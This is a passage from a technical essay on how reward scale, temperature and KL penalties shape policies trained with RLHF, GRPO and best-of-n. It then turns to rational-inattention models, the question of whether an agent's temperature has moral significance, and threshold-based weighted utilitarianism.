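A developer can fix the divergence from the reference model in the same way. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) formulates RLHF as maximizing reward subject to an average KL divergence of at most K nats. β is then the Lagrange multiplier. In the 90/10 example, with a budget of 0.073 nats, training raises the probability of the rare answer from 10% to 23% if its reward is higher by any amount. β is 1 if the reward is higher by 1, and 10 if it is higher by 10. A budget above ln 10, or 2.3 nats, allows the model to give the rare answer every time.

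Aouad and colleagues also calculate how much a budget can buy. In their model, the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the developer learns about them from M comparisons. The gain in average reward is at most

σ·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2qM)))

where q is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A budget of 2 nats can therefore raise the average by at most 2σ. Tenfold rewards have a tenfold σ, so the limit in standard deviations stays the same. They recommend a budget that grows with ln(qM), since a larger one risks exploiting errors in the reward model. A developer who follows this advice chooses how hard to optimize from the amount of data, without considering how large the rewards are.

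OpenAI researchers used an adjustable penalty in early work on RLHF. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence, such as 8 nats, and updated β by the rule

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

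new β = β·(1 + 0.1·e)

If the model has moved too far, β rises by at most 2% per update, so offsetting a tenfold increase in reward would take at least 117 updates.

Ziegler and colleagues also removed the scale at an earlier stage, by normalizing the reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on answers from the original language model. This cancels a rescaling even when β is constant, but the scores are no longer in units of raters' log-odds. If raters judge more carelessly and all the differences in reward halve, normalization restores them to their original size.

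Adaptive penalties don't always work well. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) tested one with a starting β of 0.05 and found that the reward began to fall midway through training. The model had moved so far from the original that the penalty dominated the reward.

### Dividing by the spread within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) cancels scale without any budget. For each prompt, the program samples a group of answers, scores them, and computes an advantage for each:

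advantage = (reward − group mean)/(group standard deviation)

It then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage. Suppose four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantages are 1.73 for the first answer and −0.58 for the others. If the rewards are 10, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 4.33, which gives advantages of 1.73 and −0.58 again. The update is identical. (Programs usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so extremely small rewards do produce smaller updates.)

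According to *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026), the division mainly keeps the size of the updates stable. But it also makes the strength of a reward depend on the other answers in the group. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad, Filom and colleagues show that when a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average gap between their advantages is 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate. Although the reward for a correct answer is always 1, the gap is 2 on a prompt the model gets right half the time and about 10 on one it gets right 1% of the time.

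Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out where this training ends up when there is also a KL penalty. In large groups, dividing the rewards by their standard deviation σ has the same effect as multiplying β by σ, so making the rewards ten times larger also makes the effective penalty ten times larger. In the 90/10 example with β at 1, their formula gives the rare answer a probability of 59%, whatever the size of its lead. An ordinary KL penalty gives it 23% for a lead of 1 and 99.96% for a lead of 10. With β at 0.04, the default in a popular training library when they wrote, their formula gives 99.9%.

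Groups of two answers, the smallest possible, discard even more information about reward size. The better answer always has an advantage of 1 and the other −1, whether their rewards are 100 and 0 or 1 and 0.99. The rare answer then ends at 32% when β is 1. A lead of exactly 1 would produce the same result under the reversed KL penalty, which Vojnovic and Yun show is what GRPO's penalty term amounts to in practice.

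If the scores are noisy, the result with groups of two depends partly on the size of the score difference. Suppose the rare answer gets the higher score only 73% of the time. Its average advantage over the common answer shrinks by about half, and it ends at 16% instead of 32%. With a larger lead in score, it would win more often and end higher. But multiplying both the lead and the noise by ten would change nothing, as in the logit model.

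GRPO also removes differences in reward scale between prompts, which a KL budget preserves. If the rewards for one prompt's answers differ by 0.01 and the rewards for another's differ by 100 in the same pattern, both prompts produce the same advantages. Among the answers to a single prompt, GRPO keeps reward gaps in proportion, so a gap twice as large in reward is also twice as large in advantage.

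Dividing by the spread also doesn't help when a developer adds up several rewards first. If correctness earns 0 or 1 and a style score varies by 10 points, style mostly determines the total, and dividing the total by its spread doesn't change that. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) addresses this by sampling many answers before reinforcement learning starts and using their statistics to put each reward on a common scale. The statistics stay fixed during training because recomputing them as the model changed would shift the objective.

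### Dropping the division or the penalty

If the program subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, reward scale affects the result again. Vojnovic and Yun find that the training goal then matches the reward term in ordinary RLHF, apart from a factor of 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size. The factor arises because each answer's own reward is part of the mean it is compared with. With the usual KL penalty, training shifts the log-odds between two answers by (1 − 1/G) times their difference in reward, divided by β. If the rare answer's reward is higher by 1 and β is 1, that answer ends at 22% in groups of 16 and 15% in groups of two.

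Without the KL penalty but with the division, scale has no effect. Rad and colleagues model this case as a kind of natural selection, in which answers with above-average advantages become more common. If the checker passes correct answers more often than wrong ones, the wrong answers eventually disappear, though the checker's errors slow this down. Among the correct answers, the one that was most likely at the start ends up with nearly all the probability. The finished policy therefore depends on the starting model and on which answers are correct, and its near-certainty doesn't indicate a strong preference for one correct answer over another.

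If a developer drops both the entropy bonus and the KL penalty, training becomes ordinary reward maximization, and the best policy doesn't depend on reward scale. Tenfold rewards still make each basic update ten times larger, as a tenfold learning rate would, but common safeguards weaken this effect. The widely used optimizer Adam divides updates by a running measure of their size. Many programs also stop rewarding further changes to an answer's probability once it has moved a set amount in one round, and *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows that this cutoff doesn't depend on the size of the advantages. *CorrGRPO* also cautions that rescaling advantages preserves the direction of only the reward part of an update. If there is also a KL penalty and its β stays the same, the direction of the whole update can change.

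### Using only the ranking

Best-of-n selection needs no further training. A program samples n answers from the reference model, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. If the rare answer has a 10% chance on each draw and scores higher than the common one, the program returns it with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 34% for n = 4 and 81% for n = 16.

Multiplying the scores by ten, cubing them, or replacing them with their ranks doesn't change which score is highest. The KL-penalty formula, however, depends on the size of each reward, because it multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β). Researchers call this exponential tilting.

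Suppose the reference model gives three answers equally often. Here is how often each method returns each answer for two sets of rewards, with n = 4 and β = 5.

| Rewards | Best-of-4 | Exponential tilting |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 10 | 1%, 19%, 80% | 10%, 13%, 77% |
| 0, 9 and 10 | 1%, 19%, 80% | 7%, 42%, 51% |

Tilting gives the middle answer much more often when its reward is close to the top, while best-of-4 gives it equally often either way. Best-of-16 raises the rare answer's probability from 10% to 81%, even if its reward is only 0.01 higher. An observer who mistook this for tilting with a β of 1 would infer that the reward was 3.7 higher.

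Despite this difference, n limits the KL divergence much as a KL budget does. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was, so the divergence can't exceed ln n, or 2.8 nats for n = 16. Aouad and colleagues found that the same law described how reward grows with data for both best-of-n and tilting.

The table compares the policies that each method leads to once any adjustable price has settled.

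| Method | Does multiplying every reward by ten change the policy? | What the policy depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization alone | No | Which policy has the highest expected return |
| Entropy bonus, fixed α | Yes | Reward differences divided by α |
| Entropy target, adjustable α | No | Relative differences across all situations |
| KL penalty, fixed β (exponential tilting) | Yes | Reward differences divided by β |
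| KL budget, adjustable β | No | Relative differences across all prompts |
| Reward model normalized to a variance of 1, fixed β | No | Differences relative to the overall spread |
| GRPO, fixed β | No | Relative differences within each group, or only the ranking in groups of two |
| GRPO without division, fixed β | Yes | Reward differences divided by β |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | No | Which answers score highest, and the starting model |
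| GRPO without division or a KL penalty | No, but learning speed may change | Which answers score highest, and the starting model |
| Best-of-n | No | Only the ranking |

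## Does the temperature belong to the agent or to its training?

A commenter in the forum discussion about agents with enormous stored rewards held that the absolute scale of the numbers doesn't matter if it doesn't affect how the agent functions. By this criterion, a pure reward maximizer's preference for lever A doesn't matter more if the agent stores rewards of 10 and 0 instead of 1 and 0, because it acts the same way in both cases.

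The criterion is less decisive for an agent with a fixed temperature. Multiplying this agent's rewards by ten changes its behavior, so the criterion no longer rules out a moral difference. It doesn't establish one either, since a faster motor also changes how a robot functions without giving it stronger preferences. But raising the rewards and the temperature by the same factor changes nothing, so if this agent's preferences have a strength, by this criterion it must depend on the ratio of reward to temperature rather than on the absolute scale of the rewards.

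An agent's functioning could mean only what it chooses, or also how it chooses. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, takes the wider view. He argues that a mind's moral importance depends on the number and complexity of the operations it runs that bear on well-being, and that even the learning agents of 2014 deserved a very small amount of consideration. But he gives little weight to labels. He wouldn't call a program conscious to any appreciable degree for checking a variable called "mood" and then outputting "smile" or "cry", because checking a variable is one of the most basic things software does. The same caution applies to a variable called "temperature", so we have to ask what it does in the agent and whether it is in the agent at all.

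### Four readings of one formula

*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) lists fields that use the same trade-off between utility and KL divergence, including game theory, the economics of attention, robot control, entropy regularization and the study of robust decisions. Researchers in these fields interpret the temperature differently.

Suppose A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and the temperature rises from 1 to 10. The agent then pulls A 52% of the time instead of 73%. Has its preference for A become weaker?

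If the temperature is just an engineering setting, there is no fact about how much the agent wants A beyond how it now behaves. For example, users can often change the randomness of a finished language model by setting its sampling temperature, which divides the log-odds between possible next tokens. If the same model answers one user at a temperature of 1 and another at 0.1, the log-odds are ten times as large for the second user. It would be odd to conclude that the model wants things ten times as much when it talks to that user.

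If the temperature measures error, the preference is as strong as before and the agent makes more mistakes in acting on it. People often interpret random-utility models this way, with a person misjudging each option by a random amount. One difficulty is that the agent needs something to be mistaken about. Someone who grabbed the wrong lunch will gladly swap it once a friend points this out, but an agent that pulls B 48% of the time because an entropy bonus rewarded it for doing so has done what its developers trained it to do. The functional criterion raises another difficulty, because the error reading implies that an agent with tenfold rewards and tenfold noise wants A ten times as much as the original agent, although the two function alike. To defend the reading, we would need to find something inside the agent that separates the noise from the preference.

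The temperature could also reflect how hard it is for the agent to find out which lever is better, or to control its own behavior. A higher temperature would then mean that one of these has become harder, while the agent still wants A as much as before.

Finally, the agent might want to choose randomly. It might value variety, in which case one nat of variety is now worth 10 units of reward to it instead of 1, and A matters less only relative to variety. Or it might mix its choices to protect itself against being wrong about the rewards. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) connects regularization to this kind of protection.

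The insurance is against an opponent who sees the agent's policy and then adds d_A to A's reward and d_B to B's. Either number can be negative, but the average of exp(−d_A/α) and exp(−d_B/α) must not exceed 1. With α at 1, the opponent can lower A's reward by 0.38 only if it raises B's by at least 0.62. If the agent always pulls A, the opponent can reduce its expected reward to about 0.31. If the agent chooses by coin toss, its expected reward is at least 0.5. The softmax policy, which pulls A 73% of the time, guarantees an expected reward of 0.62, the most that any policy can guarantee. A higher α allows the opponent larger changes. So on this reading, an agent with a high temperature is unsure what reward it will get, and its noisy choices don't show that it cares little about the reward.

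### Choosing as paying for information

The price reading gives the best reason to think that the temperature belongs to the agent, because a cost can be real whether or not anyone measures it. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start with a single gas molecule that is free to move around a box. Pushing it into a fraction p of the volume at a constant temperature T takes work of −kT·ln p, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Fixing the state of a coin, a door or a train also takes work in proportion to −ln p, but the conversion factor differs for each. Turning a train around takes much more energy per nat than confining a molecule.

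Ortega and Braun then derive the same rule without physics. They assume that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on the probability of what remains, that it is higher when that probability is lower, and that the costs of successive steps add up. Probabilities of successive steps multiply, so the cost has to be a logarithm, −α·ln p. Their assumptions don't determine the constant α. A decision in their model starts from prior behavior, which is what the agent would do without deliberating, and the cost is α per nat of divergence from it. This gives the KL-penalty formula, with prior behavior in place of the reference model. If α is very high, the agent follows its prior behavior.

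Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, apply the idea to someone who doesn't know what her options are worth. She starts with beliefs about the payoffs and can investigate them in any way she likes before picking the option that looks best. Investigating lowers her net payoff by λ for each nat by which it reduces, on average, the entropy of her beliefs. One way to justify this assumption is to imagine that she investigates by asking yes-or-no questions, each of which lowers her net payoff by the same amount, since the reduction in entropy is proportional to the expected number of questions.

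Matějka and McKay prove that if she investigates optimally, the probability that she picks option i when the true payoffs are v is

P(i) = p_i·exp(v_i/λ) / Σ p_j·exp(v_j/λ)

Here p_i is the probability that she picks option i, averaged over all the payoffs she considers possible. If the options look the same to her beforehand, these averages are equal and the formula is the ordinary logit model, with λ as the temperature.

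Suppose one of two buses is fast and the other is slow, and she has no idea which. The fast one is worth 1 to her and the slow one 0. With λ at 1, finding out for certain would reduce her payoff by 0.69, leaving 0.31, while guessing would give her 0.5 on average. Her best plan is a brief investigation that takes away 0.11 and leads her to the fast bus 73% of the time, for a net payoff of 0.62. The numbers match those in the example with the opponent because the two problems are mathematically identical. If the fast bus is worth 10, she investigates until she is almost certain and picks it 99.995% of the time.

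In this model, she chooses more consistently when more is at stake because checking is then worth the effort. λ also describes her, since it measures how hard it is for her to check. But her consistency also depends on what she already believes. If she thinks the red bus has a 70% chance of being the fast one, and the fast bus is worth 1, she takes the red bus 93% of the time overall, and 84% of the time when the blue bus is actually faster. If she thinks the chance is 80%, she always takes the red bus without checking, and she starts to check only when the fast bus is worth more than 1.39. If it is worth 10, she takes the red bus about 80% of the time, so the higher payoff has made her choice of bus less consistent.

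Matějka and McKay's model also makes predictions that distinguish an agent who must work to learn about her options from one who makes random errors. Adding an option can make an existing one more likely to be chosen, which can't happen in a random-utility model. The new option may give her a reason to investigate, and what she learns may favor an option she used to ignore. She also treats options she knows to be duplicates as one. If four of five buses are the same service in different colors, she groups those four together, whereas an agent with an entropy bonus treats each as a separate option.

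### Habits as a way to save effort

In Lai and Gershman's (2024) model, from *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, matching actions to situations uses up limited mental capacity, so people save some of it by relying on habit and favoring actions they take often. The log-odds of choosing one action over another are the difference in expected reward divided by the temperature, plus the log of the ratio of how often the person takes each action overall.

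In a hypothetical game, three images appear equally often and the player presses one of three keys. The first key earns a point for two of the images, the second earns a point for the third image, and the third never earns a point. With a temperature of 0.5, an ordinary softmax player presses the right key 79% of the time and each wrong key 11% of the time. A player who saves capacity never presses the useless key. But when the third image appears, she presses the first key 26% of the time, because that key is often correct.

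Lai and Gershman ran tasks like this online with 200 people. Participants leaned toward the keys they used most, especially when several images shared a correct key or there was more to remember. Time pressure strengthened this tendency. Models without a penalty for complexity couldn't explain these results. This is good evidence that some of the noise in people's choices comes from saving effort, since a softmax player's errors would not favor the most-used key.

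Even a real cost needn't behave like a fixed temperature. Lai and Gershman describe one person who has a fixed capacity and earns as much as she can with it, and another who aims for a certain average reward with as little effort as possible. In the example of two equally promising buses, all of these people would at first pick the fast bus 73% of the time, but they would react differently if its value rose from 1 to 10.

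| What stays fixed | How often she picks the fast bus when it is worth 10 |
|---|---|
| The price of information | 99.995% |
| The amount of information she can process | 73% |
| The average payoff she aims for (0.73) | 50% |

Someone who is content with 0.73 can now guess, because guessing earns 5 on average. Someone with a fixed capacity behaves like a model trained with a KL budget, so the size of the payoff makes no difference. Lai and Gershman gave both conditions of each task the same average and maximum reward to keep motivation equal, so their tasks don't show which pattern people follow.

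Dean and Neligh (2023), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, did vary the incentives. People paid more attention when more was at stake, which counts against a strictly fixed capacity. But their choices didn't fit a cost proportional to the reduction in entropy. They best fit a more general model in which attention responds more flexibly to incentives and some possibilities are harder to tell apart than others. That would help explain the child and the bicycle with a bell, since noticing a bell takes almost no effort. This result also makes it harder to treat λ as a person's temperature. Matějka and McKay note that if the cost isn't proportional to the information, λ in their formula becomes the marginal cost of information, which can differ from one choice to the next.

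### Recovering the price from choices

Suppose λ is constant after all. In *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, Kristensen and Zhu (2026) work out when an observer can recover it. The basic calculation divides a change in payoff by the change in log-odds that it causes. Say a bus is ten minutes faster on some days than on others, and passengers can't tell which days without checking. If the log-odds of taking the bus over staying home are 2 higher on the fast days, λ is five minutes of travel time per nat.

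The observer usually doesn't know how much passengers value a minute, either. Kristensen and Zhu prove that the observer can infer both λ and the payoffs people are uncertain about from people's choices, even if their prior beliefs are wrong and unknown to the observer. The proof requires at least three options and enough variation in their characteristics. The observer also has to know which characteristics affect the payoffs people already know, which affect the uncertain payoffs, and which affect the cost of information.

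The result also depends on some conventions. Kristensen and Zhu set the payoff of one option, such as staying home, to 0. They set the uncertain part of the other payoffs to 0 at one chosen point, where they also make one option's payoff rise by exactly 1 for each unit of one characteristic. In the bus example, the last convention makes a minute worth 1. If we made a minute worth 10 instead, λ would be 50 and every predicted choice would be the same. The theorem therefore gives the penalty per unit of information in minutes, but not how much a minute matters to anyone.

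It also assumes that people who look the same to the observer have the same payoffs and costs. Otherwise, a passenger who cares half as much about time could look like one whose cost of information is twice as high, much as weak desire and noisy choice looked alike in the studies of anhedonia. When Kristensen and Zhu allow for hidden differences between people, they can still recover the uncertain payoffs. But they can recover λ only if they already know part of how it varies, and even then only up to an added constant. Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, had also found limits on what an observer can infer from choices about the cost of attention.

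### One policy, two explanations

Before we can say how strong a trained agent's desires are, we have to separate desire from habit in its behavior. The main argument against realism about the temperature is that behavior alone doesn't determine this division. The identity behind DPO shows that, for any policy and any reference model that both give every option some probability, some reward makes the policy optimal under a KL penalty.

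Suppose an agent pulls A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.85 for A, and let β be 1. If the reference model is 50/50, A's reward must be higher by 0.85, so the agent wants A and has no habit favoring either option. If the reference model pulls A 90% of the time, its log-odds for A are 2.20, so B's reward must be higher by 1.35, and the agent wants B despite a strong habit of pulling A. If the reference model is 70/30, the rewards are equal, and the agent wants neither option more than the other. All three accounts predict that the agent pulls A 70% of the time, so watching more pulls won't show which is correct.

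Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, studies the special case in which a KL-regularized change in behavior is exactly a Bayesian update on new information. He interprets the log of the ratio of an outcome's new probability to its old one as a measure of how strongly the information pulls the agent toward that outcome. In our example, the pull toward A is 0.34 from a 50/50 baseline but −0.25 from a 90/10 baseline, where the negative value means that the agent moves away from A.

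Tasks with several steps leave more room. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, list every reward that makes a given policy optimal under an entropy bonus with a known temperature:

r(s, a) = f(s) + α·ln π(a|s) − γ·E[f(s′)]

Here f can be almost any function that assigns a number to each state. Suppose A and B lead to different states and γ is 0.9. Raising f by 2 in the state after A lowers A's immediate reward by 1.8, which turns its lead of 0.85 into a deficit of 0.95. The rewards in the later state rise by 2 to compensate, so the policy doesn't change, which makes this another case of potential shaping. Belomestny and colleagues use a least-squares rule to choose one reward from the list, but they describe it as a representative of the compatible rewards, so the rule doesn't identify the agent's actual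 reward.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the recovered reward also depends on the kind of regularizer.

The penalty for departing from the reference model exists only during training. When a finished language model answers a question, it doesn't consult the reference model or lose any reward for departing from it, so the training penalty isn't enough to establish the price reading. The bus passenger, by contrast, incurs a penalty each time she checks. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) claims only that such agents appear to an external observer to trade utility against divergence from their prior behavior.

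Developers can reach the same policy without a KL penalty. Fan shows that they can sample answers from the reference model and train a new model to imitate them, weighting each answer by exp(r/β). In the 90/10 example with β at 1, each rare answer counts 2.72 times as much as a common one, so the new model gives the rare answer 23% of the time, just as it would under the penalty. Here β only determines how much each example counts in training.

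The price reading could still apply to an agent that spends resources while it decides. If a model reasons for longer when a decision matters more, and weighs the benefit of longer reasoning against the resources required, it is in much the same position as the passenger.

### What could settle the division

The easiest place to look for an answer is the agent's training history. If developers trained the agent from a 90/10 reference model with β at 1, we could say that it has a habit of pulling A but wants B. We would need records of every reference model, reward and coefficient, because the last round of training alone can suggest a very different reward from the whole history.

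But relying on history conflicts with the functional criterion. Two agents trained from different reference models could end up with identical weights. They would then function identically, so under that criterion we couldn't treat one as wanting A and the other as wanting B. A reference model might also contain goals as well as habits. Language models might acquire goals from the human writing they learn from before reinforcement learning begins, and this method would count those goals as habits.

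Internal structure fits the criterion better. Some agents might compute a habit and a value separately and then add them. If researchers could find the part that computes value and switch it off, the agent would fall back on its habit. In the 70/30 example, it would pull A either 50% or 90% of the time, depending on which account was right. This evidence would be convincing only if the same intervention worked across many choices without disrupting the agent's other abilities. An agent trained with a KL penalty may not have separate parts, because training adjusts the same weights that produced its original behavior.

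Some evidence of this kind comes from animals. In *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, mice turned a wheel to report which side of a screen showed a striped pattern, and the reward for each side varied between blocks of trials. The researchers calculated the complexity of each choice from how much more likely the mouse was to make it after seeing the pattern than it was overall. Dopamine responses were weaker when policies were more complex. This suggests that complexity corresponds to something in the brain, although a correlation with dopamine doesn't show that the mouse takes complexity into account when it chooses.

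We could also multiply both rewards by the same number while keeping the habit and β fixed. The two accounts of the 70/30 agent give the same present behavior but make opposite predictions about the effect of this change.

| Stakes | Chance of pulling A with a 50/50 habit | Chance of pulling A with a 90/10 habit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 90% |
| Original | 70% | 70% |
| Doubled | 84% | 38% |
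| Ten times larger | 99.98% | 0.001% |

If we plot the log-odds against the stakes, both accounts predict a straight line. Its height at zero stakes gives the habit, and its slope gives the desire. To check that the line is straight, we would need at least three levels of stakes and would need to know how much each is worth to the agent. Doubling a payment from $10 to $20 may not double its value. The line could also bend because the habit changes, as it does for the bus passenger, whose overall preference for the red bus weakens when the stakes rise.

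If we raised the stakes by retraining the model from the 90/10 reference model with doubled rewards, it would pull A 38% of the time, but this would only confirm what we already knew about the training. To test the trained model itself, we would have to offer it choices with larger consequences and see whether its log-odds change in a regular way. Even if they changed exactly linearly with the size of the consequences, we could separate only the habit from the desire, not the reward difference from β.

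## Can choice noise serve as a common unit across agents?

We can infer the size of an agent's reward differences from its choices only in units of that agent's own noise. Some economists count one such unit as equal for everyone, which lets them compare how strongly two agents want things without asking how either of them feels.

This idea goes back to at least 1881, when the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed in *Mathematical Psychics* that pleasure be measured by the smallest increase a person can perceive. He counted every such increase equally, whatever the pleasure and whoever felt it. One person enjoying a pleasure six steps above nothing for an hour would then count as much as three people each enjoying a pleasure two steps above nothing for an hour. Edgeworth called the equality of the steps "a first principle incapable of proof" and compared it to the rule in probability theory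 that treats cases we can't tell apart as equally likely.

### Grains of sugar

Psychologists call the smallest detectable increase a just noticeable difference. They usually define it as the increase that a person identifies correctly 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

*Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) retells a 1956 example from Duncan Luce. Nobody can taste the difference between a cup of coffee with no sugar and the same cup with one grain, or between one grain and two. A coffee drinker is therefore indifferent between each cup and the next. If indifference carried over from pair to pair, she would be indifferent between no sugar and a whole bowl of it, but almost everyone prefers one to the other.

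Luce's solution was the semiorder, a kind of preference with a threshold δ built in:

she prefers x to y exactly when u(x) − u(y) > δ

If δ is 1 and three cups have utilities of 0, 0.8 and 1.6, she is indifferent between neighboring cups but prefers the third to the first. The threshold also limits which utility functions fit her preferences. Any two functions with the same δ must have the same number of whole δ-sized steps between two options, though they can differ within a step. If x is between four and five steps above y, and y is between one and two steps above z, then the gap between x and y is larger than the gap between y and z on every such function. So thresholds provide rough ratios of utility differences without any lotteries.

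They don't provide an absolute size. If we multiply u and δ by the same positive number, her preferences stay the same, just as a logit agent's choices do when we scale its rewards and temperature by the same factor. But this also means we can set δ to 1 for everyone.

Argenziano and Gilboa illustrate the comparison with two people and two outcomes. The first person's utility is higher in x by 2δ₁, and the second person's is higher in y by δ₂. Suppose δ₁ is 5 and δ₂ is 100. The raw differences are then 10 and 100, which seems to favor the second person, but in thresholds they are 2 and 1. Argenziano and Gilboa think it makes sense to conclude that the first person prefers x to y more than the second prefers y to x. (Under Luce's definition, the second person's lead has to be slightly more than δ₂ for her to have a preference at all.)

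They add that this doesn't mean society should choose x, because a society could decide to give the second person more weight. Ng, in *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability* (1997), also separates such comparisons from the question of what society should choose. He regards them as judgments of fact, which someone who wanted to minimize total welfare could accept and use for that purpose.

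### From a unit to a sum

To get from comparisons to a rule for society, Argenziano and Gilboa assume that society also has a semiorder, with its own utility u₀ and threshold δ₀. Their one axiom, Consistency, requires that if two arrangements differ only in what one person receives, society prefers one to the other exactly when that person does.

Suppose we raise one person's utility by exactly δᵢ. She has no preference between the old and new arrangements, so society can't have one either, and u₀ rises by at most δ₀. If we raise her utility by slightly more, she prefers the new arrangement, so society must too, and u₀ rises by more than δ₀. Since u₀ has no jumps, a rise of δᵢ in her utility must raise it by exactly δ₀. This holds for every person, whatever the others have, so the steps add up:

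u₀ = constant + δ₀·(u₁/δ₁ + u₂/δ₂ + …)

Each person's weight is inversely proportional to her threshold. The formula is exact when the arrangements being compared are a whole number of thresholds apart for everyone. In the two-person example, it puts x ahead of y by one social threshold, which is just too little for society to prefer x. If x were ahead by three thresholds for the first person instead of two, society would prefer x.

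The result depends on society having a threshold that is the same for everybody. If society's preferences reflected every difference, they could give people any positive weights and still match each person's preferences whenever nobody else was affected. Consistency rules this out by requiring society to be indifferent whenever only one person is affected and that person is indifferent. Argenziano and Gilboa defend this requirement by interpreting indifference as "too close to be worth worrying about". They also acknowledge that the axiom implicitly equates one person's threshold with another's, so someone who doubts Edgeworth's principle has reason to doubt the axiom too.

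Ng (1975), in *Bentham or Bergson*, had derived the same sum from a different axiom. If nobody prefers y to x, and at least half of the people prefer x to y, then social welfare is higher in x. (The condition is slightly different for odd numbers of people.) Suppose that, in a group of four, Ann and Bob each become better off by exactly one threshold, and Cat and Dan each become worse off by one threshold. Nobody notices. Under the axiom, the change would be an improvement if Ann's and Bob's gains were slightly larger, and a worsening if Cat's and Dan's losses were slightly larger. If social welfare changes smoothly, the original change must therefore leave it the same.

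A second change makes Ann and Cat better off by one threshold and Bob and Dan worse off by one, and welfare again stays the same. Together, the two changes move Ann up two thresholds and Dan down two, and leave Bob and Cat where they started. Two thresholds for Ann therefore count exactly as much as two for Dan, and the same argument works for any pair.

Argenziano and Gilboa object that this axiom counts people, which nearly assumes the addition it is meant to prove. They also object that it can favor taking a cent from someone who won't notice and giving it to someone who will, which they find deceptive. In a 2024 reply, Ng answers that most voting methods count people too. He adds that Argenziano and Gilboa's formula favors the same transfer, because it raises one person by a full threshold and lowers the other by less than one. Ng is right about the transfer, so that objection applies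 equally to both theories.

Ng's reply also explains why he calls his result unweighted utilitarianism while Argenziano and Gilboa call theirs weighted. He gets equal weights only because he measures each person's utility in thresholds to begin with, so the results don't conflict. He criticizes Consistency for assuming that people care only about what they themselves receive. If your neighbor envies your new car or breathes your smoke, he is affected even though his own possessions stay the same. Ng would hold other people's utility levels fixed instead of their possessions, but then an observer needs more than data on what consumers buy. Even where the original axiom applies, he expects market data to be too coarse to measure thresholds without experiments.

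Narens and Luce (1983) saw only modest progress on comparing utilities between people, 27 years after Luce introduced semiorders.

### The threshold of a logit agent

A logit agent has no sharp threshold, because its choices become gradually more consistent as the reward difference grows. But we can calculate the difference at which it picks the better option 75% of the time. Its log-odds are then ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, so

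δ = α·ln 3, or about 1.1α

Counting just noticeable differences therefore means dividing reward differences by 1.1α, which gives the reward-to-temperature ratio in slightly larger units. This measure stays the same when the rewards and the temperature rise by the same factor, so an agent can't gain moral weight from larger stored rewards that leave its behavior unchanged.

The choice of 75% as the standard doesn't affect a comparison between two logit agents, because any other standard would change both thresholds by the same factor. It does matter when the agents' noise has different shapes. Suppose one agent has logit noise, another has normally distributed noise, and both have a threshold of 1.1 at the 75% standard. At a 99% standard, their thresholds are 4.6 and 3.8, so the second agent counts about 21% more than the first. If an agent ignores its values and picks at random in more than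 half of its choices between two options, it never chooses the better option 75% of the time, however much better that option is, so it has no threshold and would count for nothing.

### Is sharper discrimination greater concern?

Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, support the rule with cases where it agrees with common moral views. In one, Jim uses a wheelchair, Bob can walk, and only one of them can have the parking space next to their building. Most people would give it to Jim, and the rule also favors him, because Bob would hardly notice the extra distance and a couple of steps, while Jim certainly would. The rule also favors taxing the rich more heavily, since someone who spends $500 a day won't notice another dollar and someone who is starving will.

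But a small threshold can come from either a strong preference or a low temperature. For a logit agent, the smallest noticeable distance is 1.1 times the temperature α, divided by the reward lost per meter. If Jim and Bob both have a temperature of 1, and Jim loses 0.011 per meter while Bob loses 0.0011, Jim's threshold is 100 meters and Bob's is a kilometer. The thresholds would be the same if both lost 0.0011 per meter and Jim's temperature were 0.1. We want to give Jim the space because distance is a greater burden for him. We wouldn't have that reason if he merely chose more consistently, yet the rule gives him ten times Bob's weight per meter in both cases.

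Argenziano and Gilboa discuss a case where the rule seems unfair. Two people are to share two bottles of wine, one excellent and one ordinary. A connoisseur perceives many steps between the bottles and a layperson perceives none, so the rule gives the connoisseur the better one. Argenziano and Gilboa suggest this seems wrong because the layperson could learn to appreciate good wine by drinking it. They argue that over several periods it can be worth giving the layperson some good wine now, so that society later has two people who enjoy it.

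How much this helps the layperson depends on the amount of wine and the number of periods. In the model, a person's enjoyment of a quantity w of good wine is her sensitivity times ln(1 + w), and her sensitivity can grow with what she drank in the previous period. Suppose the connoisseur has a fixed sensitivity of 1, the layperson starts at 0 and could at most approach 1, and there is one good bottle in each of two periods. Total enjoyment is then highest when the connoisseur drinks both bottles. More wine or more periods would help the layperson, but if she could never learn, maximizing the total would give her no good wine however many periods there were.

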